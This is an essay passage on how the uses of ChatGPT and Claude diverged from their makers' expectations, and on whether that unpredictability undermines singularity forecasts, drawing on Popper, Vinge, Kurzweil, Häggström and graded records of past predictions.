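OpenAI formed its product team in 2020 to build a service around its language model GPT-3, according to an engineering leader interviewed for The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI*. The service let other companies' programs send text to the model and get text back, so outside developers would decide how to use it.

Willison (2025) quotes a *Forbes* report that OpenAI shelved its public chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to concentrate on products for particular fields. It reversed that decision in November, after those products had failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had started a boom. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told *Forbes*: "None of us were like, 'This is really useful.'" IT World Canada's *OpenAI execs shocked by ChatGPT's popularity* reports that executives also told *Fortune* they had released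 the chatbot as a last resort after earlier setbacks.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview". According to a report quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, told *MIT Technology Review* that he and his colleagues had been surprised and were trying to catch up.

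OpenAI's employees misjudged the demand for ChatGPT more than its uses. The sample conversations in the launch announcement included help with a faulty program, an explanation of a theorem by Fermat, and a note to a new neighbour, and people still ask ChatGPT for all these things. But even the highest estimate among the employees was too low by a factor of at least ten. Concorde's makers had also known what their aircraft was for, but they expected too many customers.

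### What people ask ChatGPT to do

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues examined one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI. The sample covered only consumer plans and excluded users under 18 and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train its models on their messages.

To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model then labeled each message by topic and by whether it seemed to be part of someone's job, using up to ten earlier messages as context. To test this method, they compared the model's labels with human labels on a public collection of chatbot conversations.

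The share of ChatGPT messages related to work fell from 47 percent in June 2024 to 27 percent a year later. Work messages more than tripled in number over that year, but other messages increased eightfold. Practical guidance (such as tutoring and how-to advice), writing, and seeking information made up about 77 percent of use. In about two thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied. Computer programming accounted for 4.2 percent of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9 percent.

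That last figure contradicts an earlier estimate by the writer Marc Zao-Sanders, who collected examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles and ranked therapy and companionship first. Chatterji and colleagues think his sources were unrepresentative. Collections of chatbot stories probably overrepresent surprising uses, as histories of famous inventions do.

OpenAI has since published figures up to September 2026, based on a million messages a month. The table combines the figures reported in Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). The sixth row is the remainder.

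| Share of consumer messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Technical help (programming, mathematics, data) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Self-expression and everything else | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| Related to work, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

The two sets of figures disagree in places. Chatterji and colleagues put information seeking at 24 percent by mid-2025, but the newer series puts it at 18.3 percent for June 2025, even though OpenAI gave the classifying model the same instructions. Search Engine Journal found no explanation for the difference in the release. A gap of a few points between the two sources therefore means little, but both show the shares for work and writing falling.

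A separate study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), checked its automatic classifiers by hand. The agreement score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.82 for whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal purposes, but only 0.55 for what the user wanted from the chatbot. Of the messages the classifier labelled as merely expressing something, 35 percent belonged in that category. If OpenAI's classifiers have similar weaknesses, its figures for work are more reliable than its figures for people who just want to talk.

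The data also omit some of the most valuable customers. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, so it probably understates business and technical use. Some of the fall in technical help may be due to programmers moving to such agents. Even among individual accounts, the share of use that is for work varies widely by plan. Mikolaj's *Ako Slováci používajú umelú inteligenciu?* gives worldwide figures of 24.7 percent on the free plan and 68.1 percent on Pro, the most expensive.

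Chatterji and colleagues found that people who had joined by mid-2024 moved towards personal use almost as fast as users in general, so new kinds of customer do not explain most of the shift away from work. Each group of users also sent more messages over time. The researchers attribute this increase partly to better models and partly to "users slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities". The second explanation resembles what happened with approved drugs, but the message counts cannot show how much of the increase is due to each.

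### What people ask Claude to do

Anthropic's sales lean towards programmers and businesses, but the June 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 35 percent of weekday conversations in its chat product and Cowork, an agent for office work, were personal, as were just under half of weekend conversations. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at six in the evening as on average, and people most often asked for advice about sleep at around five in the morning.

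Anthropic also sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common at 17 percent, followed by documents and reports at 15 percent and guidance at 11 percent. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. These figures exclude Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

Claude's early users had narrower interests than its later ones, a pattern Anthropic called familiar in its March report. The first people to adopt a technology favour a few valuable uses, such as coding, and later adopters bring many others. The Decoder reported that coding was still the largest use of Claude's website in February 2026, at 35 percent, but that the ten most common tasks had fallen from 24 to 19 percent of traffic over three months.

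The companies' descriptions of their products cover most of these uses. When Anthropic introduced Claude in March 2023, it listed summarising, search, creative and collaborative writing, answering questions, and coding. In its account of the 2025 study, OpenAI presented ChatGPT as useful for both work and private life. These descriptions were accurate, but so broad that usage figures could hardly have contradicted them. They gave no proportions, so nobody could have used them to predict that writing's share of ChatGPT messages would fall by over a third in about two years.

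### Uses that went to plan

The history of programming supports the view that AI's makers foresaw its uses. People have wanted computers to write programs since the 1950s, when engineers called the first compilers "automatic programming". In 2021 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3, also named Codex, on code, and GitHub turned it into an assistant for programmers. The coding agents of 2026 continue that plan. Luck played a part at the start, because OpenAI's researchers had noticed that GPT-3 could write simple programs without specific training. But they recognised the use at once and pursued it.

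Companies also use AI to build AI, as Good proposed in 1965. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic, in its filing for a stock-market listing, wrote that it uses each version of Claude to help build the next. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Whether this produces an intelligence explosion is a separate question.

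Good could do so because he reasoned from what the makers themselves would want. People who design AI systems also use them, and they obviously want help with designing them. Good therefore did not need to know about consumer tastes, advertising or which other inventions would appear. Edison and Marconi, by contrast, had to guess what strangers would do with a machine.

Counting messages gives such uses too little weight, because a recipe counts as much as a working program. Anthropic found that work conversations for building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median, so building an app takes about as much computing as fifteen explanations. In April 2026, Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding shares, for the first time. Programming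 and AI research would rank much higher by money or computing power than they do in OpenAI's table of messages.

But some people who took up the coding tools were not programmers. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that coding-agent sessions among Anthropic's non-technical employees rose from two a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026. One sales representative built a customised dashboard and sales pipeline in three to four hours. The agents also created a new kind of work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of the agents.

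### Does a general-purpose system have an intended use?

Unlike a drug, a language model has no official record of what it is for. The builders of general-purpose machines have long known that they could not list every use. Ada Lovelace suggested in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine might compose music. Alan Turing pointed out in 1950 that one digital computer could do the work of many special machines if suitably programmed. When OpenAI announced its GPT-3 service in 2020, it invited customers to try it on virtually any task in English.

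If an AI system has no intended use, no use of it can depart from its makers' plans. The claim that people use technologies in ways their makers did not plan would then not apply to AI.

But companies do make narrower plans when they turn a model into products. They decide what to train it on, whom to sell it to, what to charge and which uses to forbid. The shelved chatbot and the products for particular fields were competing guesses about what people would want, and OpenAI at first chose the wrong one. Claude Code has an intended use, just as the phonograph did, but people also use it to write blog posts, usually with a single instruction. In Anthropic's chat product or Cowork, the median conversation that produces a post takes 13 rounds.

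For the underlying general system, the claim of unpredictability has to be about who will use it, when they will start, and how much they will use it for each purpose. According to OpenAI's figures, writing's share of messages fell by 12.7 percentage points between July 2024 and September 2026, and technical help's share fell by 8.9. A forecaster who assumed in July 2024 that the mix of topics would stay the same would therefore have put roughly 22 percent of messages under the wrong heading.

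Broad categories make the uses of AI look easier to predict than they are. "Practical guidance" includes both algebra lessons and exercise plans, so its share could stay the same even if people began asking for quite different things. When work messages are sorted into 165 narrower activities, use is spreading out. Across 74 countries, the ten most common activities fell from an average of 56.0 percent of each country's work messages in early 2025 to 51.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. A forecaster can nearly always be right by choosing a broad enough category, but an investor or a school could do little with a prediction such as "people will ask machines for advice".

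New abilities can also change the mix of uses suddenly. Chatterji and colleagues found that requests for images and other media jumped in April 2025, when OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and then settled well above their old level. To predict that jump, a forecaster would have needed to know what OpenAI was about to release and how much people would like it. In November 2022, OpenAI's employees knew they were about to release ChatGPT, but they still badly misjudged how much people would like it.

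## Does the unpredictability of uses refute singularity forecasts?

A forecaster who describes life in 2045 has to foresee far more than OpenAI's employees did in 2022, with far less to go on. Critics can turn this difficulty into a general argument:

1. A transformation consists in what people do with new technologies.
2. Nobody can foresee what people will do with technologies that do not exist yet.
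3. So nobody can forecast the content of a transformation.
4. So nobody can forecast its date either.

A singularity forecast may predict what will happen, when it will happen, and that the change will be very large. The argument from unpredictable uses doesn't address the size of the change. Its last step, from being unable to predict what will happen to being unable to predict when, needs more support than the premises give it.

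The first premise also leaves out some kinds of change. Vinge wrote that a machine of the sort Good described would not be humankind's "tool", any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. If he was right, the outcome would depend on what the machine did, regardless of how people wanted to use it. Technologies also have by-products, such as the smoke from steam engines that changed life in Manchester. But these exceptions don't make the future easier to describe, because by-products and the plans of superhuman machines are probably even harder to foresee than uses. The premise also fits most of Kurzweil's forecast, in which people put robots in their capillaries and spend their time in virtual environments.

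### Popper's proof and MacIntyre's wheel

The histories of the phonograph and radio show that people often fail to foresee how a technology will be used. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper tried to prove a stronger claim, that nobody can predict the course of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. He was arguing against historicism, the belief, held by some Marxists, that history follows laws a scientist could use to predict the future.

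The argument depends mainly on its second step, as a Mises Wire article points out. If a physicist could fully predict a discovery she will make next year, she would know its content today and so would already have made it. Popper held that no predictor, human or mechanical, can work out its own future results in advance, and that the same is true of a whole society.

Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, made the point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, he describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that he has just invented it, so nobody will invent it in the future. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, used the same example in 2007 to warn about planning. A Stone Age planner would miss nearly everything that matters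 without foreseeing the wheel, and foreseeing it would already put him on the way to building it.

MacIntyre's wheel argument depends on the fact that describing a wheel amounts to designing one. But many forecasts describe only what a device will do. People talked about flying machines for centuries before anyone could build one, and MacIntyre's forecaster could have predicted "something that lets one person move a load that now takes ten" without inventing anything. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by what it could do, so the wheel argument doesn't refute him.

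Some uses, such as talking to a friend in another city, are easy to describe in existing words, but others depend on ideas that nobody has yet had. To predict in 1970 that people would compete for followers by posting videos of their meals, a forecaster would first have had to invent much of the social network. Popper and MacIntyre therefore give good support to the second premise only for uses that depend on new ideas.

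Popper also limited his conclusion to developments that new knowledge might alter. He thought social scientists could still predict what would happen under stated conditions. His argument is therefore stronger against some singularity forecasts than others. Fisher and Severini distinguish "strong" transformationalists, who regard the transformation as inevitable, from "weak" ones, who think it likely. Their example of the weak kind is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who forecasts it only if current trends in technology continue and superintelligence turns out to be feasible. They count Kurzweil among the strong because he calls the singularity our "destiny" and traces it back to the formation of the first chemical structures after the big bang.

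Popper warned against treating a trend as a law. He wrote that a trend that has lasted for thousands of years can change within a decade, and gave population growth as an example. Three years later, von Foerster and his colleagues based their doomsday forecast on the population trend, which stopped holding within about a decade.

### Häggström's reply to Hattiangadi

In 2026 a version of the wheel argument appeared in a dispute about the dangers of AI. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, said in a video clip that claims of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 were baseless. Such claims assume that machines will soon be able to build machines smarter than people. She argued that nobody can say what operations a machine would have to carry out to do this, because anyone who knew how to build such a machine would have built it already. She concluded that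 there was no rational basis for concern.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who also works at the institute, replied on 7 November in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026). He likes Taleb's wheel passage and has quoted it several times, but he reads it as a call for humility, whereas Hattiangadi used the same idea to dismiss a possibility altogether. Her argument relies on nothing about AI except that the technology doesn't exist yet, so it would apply equally to every future invention. Häggström says it therefore proves too much. For instance, it would make economists' forecasts of long-run growth irrational, because growth comes mainly from new and improved technology.

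His other example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Häggström argues that, by Hattiangadi's reasoning, Rutherford was justified, and the August 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein and Szilard warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons had no rational basis.

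Häggström is right that people can have good reason to worry about a machine that nobody knows how to build. Szilard's 1933 idea required an element whose nucleus would absorb one neutron and release two, but he didn't know which element would do it. The idea was enough to make the danger worth taking seriously, but not to predict when it would arrive, and Szilard spent years on the wrong elements. By the time of the letter to Roosevelt, physicists had found that uranium nuclei split and release neutrons, so a forecaster could at least ask how long the engineering would take.

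Hattiangadi's point about operations is also weak when applied to AI. Engineers who train a neural network don't specify the operations it will carry out, and language models have acquired abilities that nobody programmed into them. Knowing how to build something is also different from having built it, since construction can take years and a great deal of money.

Part of her argument still holds, because anyone who predicts a singularity by 2030 needs evidence that present methods will lead to smarter-than-human machines by then, and the fact that other inventions have surprised sceptics isn't evidence of that. Häggström's comparison with growth forecasts doesn't provide it either. Economists predict growth of a few percent a year because economies have grown at such rates for a long time, whereas no economy has yet been through an intelligence explosion. Häggström doesn't offer a date himself,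 but refers readers to technical studies of recursive self-improvement, which he considers a much better guide than either a dismissal or a slogan.

He also has an argument that holds even if the odds are low. If people refuse to think about technologies before they exist, they must rely on trial and error. This has mostly worked, because when an inventor died in a crash, others could improve the design. But if a superintelligent machine did not share human values, there might be nobody left to learn from the mistake. The argument supports taking precautions, but it doesn't show that such a machine is likely to arrive.

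### Can a forecaster know when without knowing what?

The argument's last step assumes that forecasters cannot date a transformation they cannot describe. But people can often estimate when a change will happen without knowing all that it will involve. For example, parents can predict roughly when a child will leave home without knowing what job the child will take. They can do this because they know when many other children left home, whereas a singularity forecaster has no comparable set of earlier singularities.

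Forecasters can appeal instead to the number of possible uses. Suppose that cheap machine intelligence has fifty possible uses, each with an independent 5 percent chance of transforming ordinary life by 2045. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent,

although a forecaster who picked any one of them would have a 95 percent chance of being wrong. Ignorance about which use will matter is therefore compatible with confidence that some use will.

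The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the fifty uses are independent. All of them might need the same missing piece, such as software that can be trusted to act without supervision. If they do, and there is an even chance that nobody will write such software by 2045, the 92 percent falls to 46 percent. No one knows how to count the possible uses or estimate their chances either, so the calculation only illustrates what a good argument for a date would look like.

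Unforeseen uses also make the date less certain. A use that needs the computing power of one brain could arrive decades before one that needs the power of all human brains, and a use that requires new factories or clinical trials will spread more slowly than one that people can download. A forecaster who doesn't know which use will transform life doesn't know how much computing power it will need or how long it will take to spread. This objection should widen Kurzweil's forecast from a single year to a range of years, but it doesn't rule out forecasting a range.

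The unpredictability of uses weakens predicted singularity dates less when they depend on an intelligence explosion, because the decisive use, designing better AI, is already known. Forecasters still have to estimate how much each improvement in AI would speed up the next.

### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge responds by making unpredictability part of the forecast. He observed that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their most fantastic stories millions of years ahead, but now even their most careful extrapolations soon reached a future they could not know. He thought the event that set off the singularity would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it. According to Fisher and Severini, he had already written in 1983 that people could be more certain of the singularity than of the technical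 process that would bring it about.

A critic who tells Vinge that nobody can foresee how people will live after the singularity is therefore agreeing with him. But the future of recorded sound was also hard to foresee in 1878, so unpredictability alone is no sign that a singularity is near. Vinge needs to show that the coming future is harder to foresee than earlier ones were, and explain why.

*Talk for USENIX'05* (2005), a set of slides for a conference of computer professionals, argues that life after the singularity would be "intrinsically less knowable" than the results of earlier advances, because minds greater than ours would shape it. It compares a person speculating about that life to a tadpole speculating on wetlands management. The claim that such a future is less knowable is more modest than the claim that it is absolutely unpredictable, and easier to defend.

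Bostrom thought that people could predict some things beyond the singularity with reasonable confidence. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes his comment, a response to Vinge, in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). Bostrom's example was that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He suggested that a fairly small number of hypotheses might cover what the world would then be like. His example has some logic, since more matter and energy would help with almost any goal. But it assumes that the superintelligence has goals that more resources would serve, and it doesn't show whether people would still exist or how they would live.

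In the 2005 slides, Vinge also told his audience not to "buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", although he had taken his own earlier dates for the singularity largely from a hardware trend. He advised them to work out several credible scenarios instead, and offered four. In the first, a failure of semiconductor technology leaves the world without computers. In the second, hardware stops improving and programmers spend their lives patching old software. The third is the singularity, which he called the most likely of the non-disastrous scenarios. In the fourth, governments use networks of tiny computers to enforce the law everywhere. He admitted that these could not cover every surprise, but hoped that considering them would leave people more flexible than betting on one vision.

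That is a sensible way to plan when a technology's uses are unknown. Merely declaring the future unknowable can do harm. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, observes that the prospect of a singularity already changes behaviour, because people who see nothing beyond the next few decades begin to treat haste as a virtue.

### Is technology like a gas?

Kurzweil defends prediction by limiting it to broad trends. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he says that most inventors fail because the market is not ready for their working inventions. He began studying trends to get the timing right. Kurzweil (2006) granted that nobody could predict the fate of a particular project, but offered to predict the cost of computing in 2010, the cost of reading one unit of DNA in 2012, and the resolution of brain scanners in 2014. He compared this to a gas, which is predictable as a whole although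 no single molecule is, and later used the same comparison in his reply to Allen.

The statistics behind the comparison are sound for a gas. When a total is the sum of many independent parts, the errors in the parts tend to cancel. Suppose that each part has a typical error of 100 percent, and write wᵢ for the share of the expected total that comes from part i. The typical error of the total is then

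√(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …).

For n equal parts this is 1/√n, which is tiny when n is very large, but it stays large when a few parts make up much of the total.

| What makes up the total | Typical error of the total |
|---|---|
| The molecules in a litre of air, about 2.5 × 10²² equal parts | Less than a billionth of 1 percent |
| 1,000 equally important inventions | 3% |
| 1,000 inventions, ten of which provide half the total | 16% |
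| 1,000 inventions, one of which provides half the total | 50% |

If one of a thousand inventions provides half of the total, the total is only about as predictable as it would be with four equal inventions. Even these figures overstate predictability, because they assume that the forecaster knows in advance how important each invention is likely to be.

In *The Black Swan*, Taleb calls a world in which most things stay close to an average, as in a gas, "Mediocristan", and one in which a few winners take nearly everything "Extremistan". A *Book Review* on the blog Slate Star Codex explains that drug sales belong to Extremistan because one blockbuster can double a company's income or multiply it by ten. Taleb's prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, goes further and claims that a small number of rare events explain almost everything in our world, and that almost no technology of note came from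 design and planning. He asks readers how many inventions in their lifetimes came on a schedule. His claim is too sweeping, because each new generation of computer chips did so for several decades.

The gas comparison works fairly well for the prices that Kurzweil offered to predict. Engineers make computing cheaper through thousands of small improvements, and Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts of falling costs hold up if they include a realistic margin of error. But unlike gas molecules, people can respond to forecasts. Chip companies knew about Moore's law and organised their research to keep up with it, which explains some of the regularity. When a forecast is alarming, people may instead try to prevent what it predicts.

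A small group of people can also change the whole course of events, which no small group of molecules can do. In *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his own books, the historian Michael Bess criticises Kurzweil and recalls how close Kennedy and Khrushchev came to nuclear war in October 1962. If they had made different decisions that month, the price of computing in 1990 would not have followed the trend.

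Kurzweil's comparison with a gas is much weaker for the transformation itself, because uses are so unequal. The number of uses may be predictable, like the pressure of a gas, but the change in people's lives depends on a few particular uses, which are hard to predict, like the paths of single molecules. E-mail alone, for example, soon made up most of the ARPANET's traffic. In the study of new drugs, someone who knew how many new applications the drugs had acquired might have made a decent guess at the number for the next year's drugs, but not at which of those applications would save many lives.

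Kurzweil does cite one trend that concerns use. The telephone took half a century to reach a quarter of the American population, and the Web took only about seven years. If adoption kept speeding up, a forecaster could estimate how fast the public would take up a successful product. But his chart can include only inventions that reached that share of the population. In 2006, nobody could have used it to predict which new products would fail, or what people would do with the ones that succeeded.

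### Newitz on changing desires

Even a forecaster who correctly guessed what machines would do for people might be wrong about whether people would want it. The journalist Annalee Newitz made this objection in 2010 in io9's *Why the Singularity isn’t going to happen*. A believer had told Newitz that eating potato chips after the singularity would bring ecstasy, because heightened senses would let people concentrate completely on the chip. Newitz saw this as a failure of imagination, since the believer had taken something he liked and intensified it, as in a child's idea of heaven.

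According to Newitz, powerful technologies change the world so much that people no longer want what their ancestors wanted. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, pamphleteers predicted that machines would bring an age of leisure. The machines arrived, but so did polluted cities, which shocked Friedrich Engels when he walked through Manchester, and people now spend much effort trying to undo the effects of industry. A promise that the future will satisfy present desires will therefore fail, even if the technology works as promised.

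Newitz's other main example, penicillin, is less convincing. The essay says that the drug left people just as vulnerable to disease in the long term, because bacteria evolved resistance. Resistant bacteria kill many people, but far fewer people in rich countries die of bacterial infections than did before antibiotics. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, also foresaw resistance, warning in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little of the drug could breed resistant microbes.

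Some desires also last. People in 1800 wanted to avoid pain and keep their children alive, as people do now. Kurzweil's promise to reverse ageing appeals to a desire of this kind, so Newitz's objection applies less to it than to the promise of better potato chips. But Newitz argues that people could live forever only by becoming so unlike themselves that "living forever" would no longer mean the same thing. Vinge reached a similar conclusion in 1993. He wrote that a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, while a mind that grew without limit might feel little kinship with the person it once was.

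The novelist Cory Doctorow largely agreed with Newitz in Boing Boing's *The Singularity won't be heaven*, but he defended novels about the singularity, which are often about the problems hidden in solutions. He thought forecasters commonly assume that a technology will advance far enough to help them and then stop before it disrupts them. Record companies correctly expected cheap disc players in every room, which would let them sell people their music collections again on CD. They didn't expect people to soon copy the discs and share the music over the internet. They might have avoided that mistake by extending the trends in computing further, so the example also gives some support to Kurzweil's method.

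These objections most weaken a singularity forecast's promises about what life will be like. To describe daily life in 2045 in detail, a forecaster must guess which uses of technology will matter, what by-products they will have, and what people will want by then. However, Newitz's essay does not establish the claim in its title. If new technology changes even people's desires, it has transformed their lives, though not in the way anyone promised.

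### Unforeseen uses and the size of the change

The unpredictability of uses does the least to weaken the claim that the change will be very large. Unforeseen uses can make a technology more important than its inventors expected, as e-mail did for the ARPANET. They may also be trivial, while the planned uses fail. Unpredictability alone is therefore no reason to expect more or less change than a forecaster predicts.

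The unpredictability of uses is equally a problem for people who confidently predict little change. Someone who says that AI will help programmers and office workers but change little else is predicting that people won't find other major uses for it, and they can't know that if uses are unpredictable.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a paper by two sceptics about rapid progress, makes the corresponding point about inventions. It acknowledges that many experts have declared technologies such as flight impossible and soon been proved wrong, but argues that "the same arguments can be mirrored", because experts may also fail to imagine everything that could hold a technology back. It compares technical development to crossing a foggy forest in which immovable boulders block some of the paths. The comparison is fair, but fog also hides open paths. The comparison therefore supports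 a wide range of possible dates, and the paper needs other evidence for a probability below 1 percent.

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz faces the same difficulty with forecasts of human extinction. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports two sets of estimates that she discusses in her book *Prophecy*. Nine expert forecasters put the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 percent. A larger study, which included 89 people with unusually good forecasting records, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by the end of this century at 0.38 percent. The questions differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain an eightyfold gap. Véliz writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", yet she thinks the lower estimate is probably closer to the truth. Cluelessness does not support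 either estimate over the other, so she needs another reason for her preference. She could cite the forecasters' records, although people earn such records mostly on questions about the next few months or years.

Taleb mentions the same symmetry in a footnote to his prologue, where he writes that a highly expected event that fails to happen is also a Black Swan. Anyone certain of a singularity in 2045 risks this kind of surprise, as does anyone certain that 2045 will look much like today.

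Rich economies have grown by a few percent a year for a very long time, through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and computers, which gives sceptics a better reason to expect modest change. But this argument extends a trend, so a sceptic who relies on it has to allow, as Kurzweil does, that the trend might break.

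## How have dated forecasts, and the sceptics' own, turned out?

Forecasters and sceptics both have to guess how long existing trends will last, and enough of their dates have passed to check some of the guesses. Neither side has a good record. Sceptics have often given no dates, which makes their mistakes harder to count.

### From Adams to Vinge

The American historian Henry Adams made one of the earliest dated forecasts. In *A Law of Acceleration*, Adams (1904) pictured a new mass entering a balanced system of forces and accelerating until the system reaches a new balance. He based his rate of progress on world coal output, which had doubled about every ten years since 1840. Fisher and Severini, who consider him an overlooked forerunner of the singularity forecasters, report that he later expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025.

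That date comes from a 1909 essay in which Adams divided history into phases and supposed that the length of each, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. If the mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next about 4, and thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase instead lasted until 2000, the next two phases would last 20 years and 4 or 5 years, and thought would reach its limit in about 2025.

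According to the Hudson Institute's *Our Singular Century*, ChatGPT arrived a few years before Adams's date. This ignores his other date, 1921, and makes the method seem more reliable than it is, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. The mechanical phase lasted 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the next phase would have lasted 60 months, or five years. Thought would then have reached its limit in 1905, four years before Adams wrote the essay. He may not have meant the arithmetic literally. Burich (1987) argues that historians have misread Adams's mixture of science and history because they missed his love of paradox.

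Good's forecast failed more plainly, since the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. But he had said only that such a machine was more probable than not. Someone who gives each of ten events a 60 percent chance should expect about four of them not to happen, so one miss is weak evidence against Good's judgement.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10¹³ calculations per second to match a human brain. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030, and he thought robots as intelligent as people would be common within fifty years. Supercomputers reached that speed early, and by late 2010 the fastest was about 250 times as fast as he required, yet no machine could do most of what people do. Moravec later raised his estimate for the brain to 10¹⁴ calculations per second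 and predicted robots with human intelligence around 2040.

Vinge expected the singularity to come between 2005 and 2030. It did not come before 2005, and about four years of the range remain. He also expected hardware performance to level off early in a world without a singularity, but this levelling-off did not happen. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in about 2005 because faster chips ran too hot. Chip designers put several processors on each chip instead, and total computing power kept growing.

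### How accurate were Kurzweil's predictions?

Kurzweil has made far more dated predictions than these four. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains long lists for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong (2013) reported how nine volunteers graded the 2009 list. He had divided it into 172 statements, which the volunteers could mark as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Each volunteer took the statements in a different random order and graded as many as they were willing to, from 10 to all 172.

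Armstrong gave Kurzweil's predictions until 2011 to come true, because he thought Kurzweil had forced many of them into a ten-year format. A prediction counted as true only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. Armstrong told volunteers not to give vague statements the benefit of the doubt, but also not to penalise trivial ones. A second group, on the volunteering website Youtopia, graded the same list but chose which statements to work on.

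In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own 147 predictions for 2009, judging 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He had judged 89 predictions entirely correct and 13 essentially correct in an earlier tally of 108, which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* discusses.

In 2020 Armstrong recruited 34 volunteers to grade 105 statements Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. The instructions, in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, were to ignore any effects of the Covid-19 pandemic. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false, with 10 percent undecided.

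| Graders | Year predicted | Statements | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong | Partly right or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% | 11% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% | 10% |

Kurzweil scored his predictions for 2009 about twice as high as Armstrong's volunteers did, mainly because he read his own words more generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct, citing music players worn on sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this essentially correct after counting the printer on the desk, and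 noted that phones and laptops were starting to contain several processors each. Few readers in 1999 would have imagined either prediction coming true in that way.

Kurzweil also counts a prediction as essentially correct if it comes true within a couple of years of its date. He argues that his critics say he is off by decades or centuries, not a few years, or that the thing will never happen. He had predicted a supercomputer that could perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, which one critic called "wildly, laughably wrong". The fastest machine at the end of 2009 ran at about one eleventh of that speed, but IBM's Sequoia reached it in 2012. With exponential growth, one would expect such a large error in speed to mean an error of only a few years in the date. His rule is fair to someone who predicts a direction, but less suitable for a forecast whose main claim is a date.

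Graders can also get different scores by dividing the text differently. If a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 75 percent chance of being right, grading the parts separately gives an average score of 75 percent, while requiring all three to be right gives 42 percent. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions* (2022), checked a Wikipedia list that an admirer had cited to support the 86 percent figure, and judged 7 percent of the predictions accurate.

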